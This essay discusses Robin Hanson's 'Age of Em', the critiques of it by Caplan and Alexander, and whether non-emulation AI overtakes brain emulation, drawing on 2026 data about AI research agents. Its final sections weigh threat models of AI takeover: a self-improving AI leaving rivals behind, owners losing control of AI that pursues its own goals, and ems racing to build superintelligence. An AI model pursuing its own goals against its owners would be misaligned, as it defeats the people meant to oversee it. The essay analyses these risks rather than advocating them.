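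The remaining question is whether fear makes people worse at creative work. In his reply to Hanson, Caplan cites the Soviet nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of death and quickly built Stalin a bomb. Their success shows that frightened people can do original work, but not that the threat improved it. Hanson points to the few hundred most productive people alive today, none of whom are motivated by torture. But those people can resign, so they are poor evidence about workers who can't. An em employer could test the question by running the same worker with and without threats. Until then, Hanson's view seems more likely for most skilled jobs, but it is not very reassuring, because he accepts that total control might be more efficient in some jobs and that, if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill all of those jobs.

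Hanson and Caplan also disagree about how docile ems would be. Hanson challenged Caplan to test his 90% guess on five random pages, and Caplan judged them about 80% wrong. Hanson set aside a few quotations as misread or beside the point, and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19. Six of those came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like, with no real personality and no quarrels.

Hanson objects that employers also want initiative and persuasion, and that he found no research showing robot-like workers to be the most productive. He found instead that psychologists group docility with traits linked to neuroticism, which lowers productivity. However, he told Fitch that schools and large organisations already reward conformity, that this trend would plausibly continue among ems, and that ems would probably be less creative than people today. This partly aligns him with Caplan.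 Ems who are more obedient than today's employees but still recognisably human seem more likely than either robot-like ems or a thousand clans of strong-willed champions.

### Alexander's Ascended Economy

Alexander worries less about threats than about changes to ems' minds. He takes the idea of an "Ascended Economy" from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. In his example, a company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Banks run by other algorithms replace its shareholders, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to similar companies. Each change makes the company more efficient, but in the end the economy grows without benefiting anyone. Alexander sees the em world as an early stage of this process.

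The next stage would be to tweak ems' minds. Hanson allows that ems might suppress their sexuality if it took up too much time, and Alexander replies that he can already do this to a patient with a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil. Stimulants would be much safer for ems, who have no bodies to harm and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong, so an employer could stop a worker's mind from wandering at all. Worse, an employer who controlled an em's reward centre could make it want nothing except the task in front of it, which Alexander considers more abject than slavery.

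In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that evolution kept these traits because they were useful. Breaks raise productivity even in well-motivated workers. Letting their minds wander helps people notice problems and opportunities they would miss while focused, and love and office politics help them form the relationships they need at work. He adds that Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays, is the sort of person an em economy would copy largely unchanged.

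This defence works well for ems who plan, manage and train, but less well for spurs. A copy that will last an hour has little use for love or office politics, and if its task is routine, it may not need a wandering mind either. An employer could leave the original em alone and drug only the copies. Since Hanson expects most ems at any moment to be spurs, most em experience could then be close to what Alexander fears, even if every original kept a rich inner life. Productivity tests could show how much employers would gain from doing this.

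No such test could show whether the result would be bad, because Hanson and Alexander could accept the same description of an em's day and still judge it differently. Hanson says Alexander holds forager values and sees worth only in leisure, although people today admire many workaholics. Alexander accepts that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to ems who are happy working 18 hours a day because employers selected them for it. He objects anyway, because he values more than happiness and security, and is willing to defend his values even if they are "provincial and arbitrary".

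### Would ems be conscious?

Hanson sets this question aside, but Caplan thinks Hanson has implicitly answered it by calling ems our descendants and writing very little about the humans who would become rich. Hanson replied that he describes ems with ordinary words for people because the alternatives would be unreadable, and that little would happen to humans in a year or two.

Most of the forecast doesn't depend on whether ems are conscious, because an em that behaves like the person it copies will do the same work and ask for the same pay either way. A reader on Econlib suggested that engineers would remove self-awareness and keep the intelligence. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a separate part of the brain that engineers could cut out to do this. Alexander isn't sure what consciousness would mean for workers who could think only about their current task.

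Whether ems are conscious matters more to judging their world than anything else in the book. Caplan doubts that a simulation could be conscious, and says that ems would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. He therefore calls his own scenario, in which humans grow rich and safe on the work of terrified em slaves, a great outcome. If he is wrong about consciousness, billions of people in that scenario would be working under threat of torture. Watching the ems could not prove him right, because a good enough copy of a human brain would plead for mercy whether or not it was conscious.

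## Whether other AI comes first, and which predictions then still hold

Hanson's forecast depends on ems arriving before non-emulation AI, which engineers build or train without copying a brain, can do most human jobs. In 2016 he thought this likely, mainly because AI research seemed so slow. Ten years later, non-emulation AI is far ahead of brain emulation. Some of his predictions still apply to it because they depend only on employers being able to copy workers cheaply, but others depend on those workers having human minds.

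### Why Hanson expected ems first

The argument goes back to an August 2012 blog post, *AI Progress Estimate*, in which Hanson guessed that in 20 years AI research had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability, at least in the areas he knew best, without noticeably speeding up. A few veterans at a conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked specialists he met at talks and workshops the same question and added their answers to the post. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie said 20% for language, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robots that grasp objects.

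In the book, Hanson extrapolated these answers linearly. A field that covers 5% of the distance every 20 years needs 400 years to cover all of it, and one that covers 10% needs 200. He expected ems within roughly a century, by which time other AI would have covered between a quarter and half of the distance.

Alexander objected in *Book Review* that Hanson had relied on informal chats rather than formal surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years. Hanson had also not asked any neuroscientists the equivalent question about scanning and simulating brains, relying instead on a few hopeful articles by futurists. He had cited a study of government spending on farm research and crop yields as evidence that more research money would not speed up AI by much.

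Hanson had a decent reason to ask about past progress, because experts know their field's record better than its future, as the blog Bayesian Investor pointed out in June 2016. Open Philanthropy also found that most of the formal surveys, like Hanson's, had badly chosen samples. The only exception it made was for a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. But neither point justifies asking about only one of the two technologies. Brain researchers might well have given answers far below 5%.

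Extrapolating in a straight line was a bigger mistake. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compares Hanson's survey of about 15 experts with a larger one that asked the same kind of question. Extrapolating from the experts' answers to Hanson puts human-level AI 372 years away, while doing the same with the larger survey puts it 36 years away. The method assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but a few subfields might be enough, and some important ones might not exist yet. For example, nobody in 2012 could have reported 20 years of progress on large language models.

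Experts may also have answered on a different scale from the one Hanson had in mind. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that some people don't count steady exponential growth as acceleration. A field that is 5% of the way there and adds another 5% every 20 years needs 380 more years. If its total progress doubles every five years instead, it needs about 22.

The later answers Hanson collected should have made him more cautious. The three experts he added between July 2015 and July 2016 all said that progress had sped up in the previous few years. One of them, Henry Kautz, was talking about language. By about 2023, language models matched people on most standard language tasks, and in one informal test a model from OpenAI solved nine out of ten letter puzzles of the sort Mitchell had used to study analogy. Dollar's estimate for grasping has held up better, since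 robots still find handling objects hard.

### Where the two paths stand in late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how well the company's AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, do research. In October, they completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time on the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still regards humans as central to AI development. So this non-emulation AI can't yet do most human jobs, but it can do some skilled research tasks that would take a person hours, which is hard to reconcile with the view that human-level AI is still centuries away.

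Brain emulation is at a much earlier stage. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) reports that researchers have complete wiring maps only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest human sample mapped down to the synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about a cubic millimetre, or less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

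The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

In 2016 Alexander mocked the field for "struggling to make a worm that will wriggle". *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, names BAAIWorm as the most advanced simulation of a whole animal. It reproduces the worm's basic movements, but it can't learn and doesn't copy any individual worm, though biologists have had the wiring diagram for nearly four decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "a matter of when, not if", and likely a few decades away. Hanson's guess of about a century for ems may therefore be about right, or even too long, but he was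 wrong about other kinds of AI.

Alexander had also predicted, from the history of engineering, that other AI would come before brain emulations. Copying biology closely tends to be harder than getting the same result another way. People built cars without imitating muscle, aeroplanes without flapping wings, and power stations without copying how cells digest fuel.

### Which enabling technology arrives last

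Hanson thinks ems would take the world by surprise only if cell models were the last of the three technologies they require to arrive. Cheap computers and finished scans would already exist, so one group's discovery could make large numbers of ems possible almost at once. If computing or scanning came last, people could prepare while computing prices fell or while scanning progressed from worms to mice to humans.

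The LessWrong memo gives rough figures for all three technologies, which its author estimated with an AI model's help. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a kind no one has yet assembled and cost around $4 billion. The cell models are the most uncertain part, especially the rules for how synapses change over hours and days as a brain learns. A model with slightly wrong rules might still talk sensibly but gradually become less like the original person, as someone might after years on a drug.

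Computing is less advanced than Hanson's scenario requires. The memo estimates that one em at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. On its middle estimate, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 such ems, or two kilo-ems, which run a thousand times faster, if cost rises in proportion to speed as Hanson assumes. A surprise breakthrough in cell models would then produce only a few very expensive ems, and everyone else would have years to prepare while the price fell. That makes the sudden, narrow transition Hanson worried about less likely.

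Other AI may bring ems closer. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing of its neurons. Better AI is now removing much of the cost of correction. The memo estimates that if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would still take at least about a year, because even a very clever planner would have to wait for tissue to be fixed, sliced and stained. But if ems arrived second, other AI would already be doing much of the work in the economy. Employers would hire ems only for jobs in which a copied human was better or cheaper, and there might never be enough demand for the book's billions of em workers.

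### What Hanson has said since

Hanson has not changed his mind much. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he put human-level AI at least a century away and perhaps several. Later, when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, he gave a median date of 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*. He was "pretty sure" it would not come within 30 years, and offered to bet on that. He also thought ems "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. In 2026 he gave a talk with the book's title at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

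Hanson's main reason for discounting impressive AI demonstrations is that they have appeared every decade since 1950. He left graduate school to work in AI in 1983 because of one. He prefers to track income. Far more goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI, whose share has been very low and slow to rise. This is a better measure than asking experts for percentages, because it counts work that someone thought worth paying for.

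It can also lag badly, since it misses what AI can do until firms start using it. And in at least one workplace, it no longer suggests that AI is far off. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. OpenAI makes the AI and doesn't pay list prices for it, so the figures overstate its spending. Still, if other industries begin to use AI this heavily, Hanson's own test would imply a much earlier date than his.

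### Predictions that need only cheap copies

Hanson separates the growth forecast from the rest of the book. He expects the economy to double every few months or faster once any human-level AI is as cheap to rent as a human worker, but he says the kind of society that results depends on the kind of AI.

Two of Hanson's predictions about work have already come true for non-emulation AI. Developers train a model once, at great expense, and then spread that cost over as many copies as their chips can run, as he expected for ems. Users also start an agent for one task and close it afterwards, much as employers in his forecast would use a spur. Agents share the disadvantage he saw in spurs, since what they learn on the job is lost unless someone saves it.

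Hanson predicts low wages for workers that employers can copy. For an AI agent, the equivalent of a wage is the price customers pay to run it, which competition should push down towards the cost of chips and electricity. Copying alone won't lower the price this far, because a company with the only model good enough for a job can charge well above cost, just as an em clan without rivals could hold out for high wages. A test of the prediction should therefore compare the price of AI work with the cost of running it in jobs where several companies' models do equally well.

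The US unemployment rate, which was 4.0% in November 2026, can't test Hanson's prediction about the pay of copies, because it measures only how many people want work and have none. It does show that AI has not yet pushed most humans out of work, but Hanson wouldn't expect AI to do that while it can do only part of most jobs.

Suppose a consultant needs ten hours to write a report, and AI takes over nine of them at almost no cost. The consultant can then produce ten reports in the time one report used to take. If clients want 20 times as many reports at the new price, firms will hire twice as many consultants. If clients want only five times as many, half the consultants will have to find other work. In both cases the tenth hour still needs a human, so pay for that hour need not fall to the price of a computer. It may well rise, since each human hour now yields a whole report instead of a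 tenth of one. Consultants compete directly with copies of the AI only when it can also do the tenth hour, and do it more cheaply.

The same logic implies slower growth. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, calls the tasks that still need people "weak links". US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links, but that this would take decades. At 5%, income per person doubles in about 14 years. The doubling time of months that Hanson forecasts would require machines to take over physical work as well, including building, mining and repairs, which AI that works only through a screen can't do.

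Firms can also be slow to adopt AI that already exists. Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. During that gap, employment figures would look reassuring even if Hanson were right about wages. Pay within individual occupations would give an earlier sign. If he is right, pay should collapse in jobs that AI can do from start to finish, even while it holds steady or rises in jobs that AI only assists.

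### Predictions that need human minds

Much of the rest of the book depends on ems having human brains. A language model can sound like a person without having one. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish programs that reproduce the inner processes causing a person's behaviour from programs that reproduce only the behaviour. They imagine a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if you asked about a childhood event the diary didn't mention, it would probably invent a memory. An em would remember the event, or know that it had forgotten.

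There is little reason to expect language models to need rest, even if they can write movingly about being tired. Hanson predicted hour-long tasks because humans get tired, whereas an AI agent can keep working until it makes a mistake it can't recover from. His prediction about retirement doesn't apply either, because today's models have no savings to live on and companies replace them when better ones are ready. He also forecast a return to religion and other farmer values, based on how poverty affects humans, and AI has no obvious equivalent of that effect.

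Clans are a partial exception. Millions of copies of one model share a character, skills and weaknesses, so an employer who has worked with one copy knows roughly what to expect from the next. But Hanson's clans also invest, bargain and look after their members, because the members own what they earn and care about one another. Copies of today's models own nothing, and the company that runs them collects the income.

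The argument that humans would keep their property is weakened most if other AI comes first. Non-emulation AI would have no retirees to protect and no human relatives, so it would lack two of the reasons Hanson gave for ems to respect human savings. His other reason still holds, because whoever owns the AI would still want courts and contracts. Alexander thought this was enough to let humans live off their investments for a while, even in an economy with no human workers. That seems optimistic if the AI systems ever pursue their own goals, because the owners' interest in the law would not protect anyone after they lost control of the AI.

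### Could one AI take over?

Hanson dismisses the idea that a single AI might improve its own design, leave every competitor behind and take over the world. He compares it to "a super-villain comic book plot", with a lone genius, a hidden laboratory and unstoppable weapons. Alexander replied that the idea sounds ridiculous only because of how Hanson words it. Described plainly, he argued, a company or university builds an AI that can rewrite its own code, and its intelligence then grows very fast. He found this no stranger than a civilisation passing from humans to ems in a year or two. He thought it was Hanson's scenario that resembled science fiction, because it keeps people at the centre, like a space film in which humans still pilot the fighters.

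Bergal (2019), who interviewed Hanson, explains that his argument concerns what he calls lumpiness, or whether AI advances through a few big discoveries or many small ones. Hanson believes it advances steadily through small ones. No project would then get far ahead of the rest, and he expects dangerous faults to show up in working systems while there is still time to fix them.

OpenAI's figures look more like a trickle of improvements. Its agents' success rate doubled in just seven months, but the gains were uneven across many kinds of task and didn't come from a single insight. However, Hanson's own growth forecast makes small leads much more dangerous. If two projects both double in size every T months and one is L months ahead, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as big. A three-month lead makes the leader about 1% bigger when doubling takes 15 years, but eight times as big when doubling takes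 a month.

A steady trickle of advances therefore protects the world only if rivals catch up quickly relative to the leader's growth. People can measure this by recording how many months a second and a third company take to match each new model, and whether that gap shrinks as progress speeds up.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a comment on *Book Review* that the danger would remain even if ems arrived first, because they would build superintelligent AI themselves after a year or two. Ems would have more time to make it safe because they think fast, but they would be racing one another to finish it, and some of them might have had their values altered.
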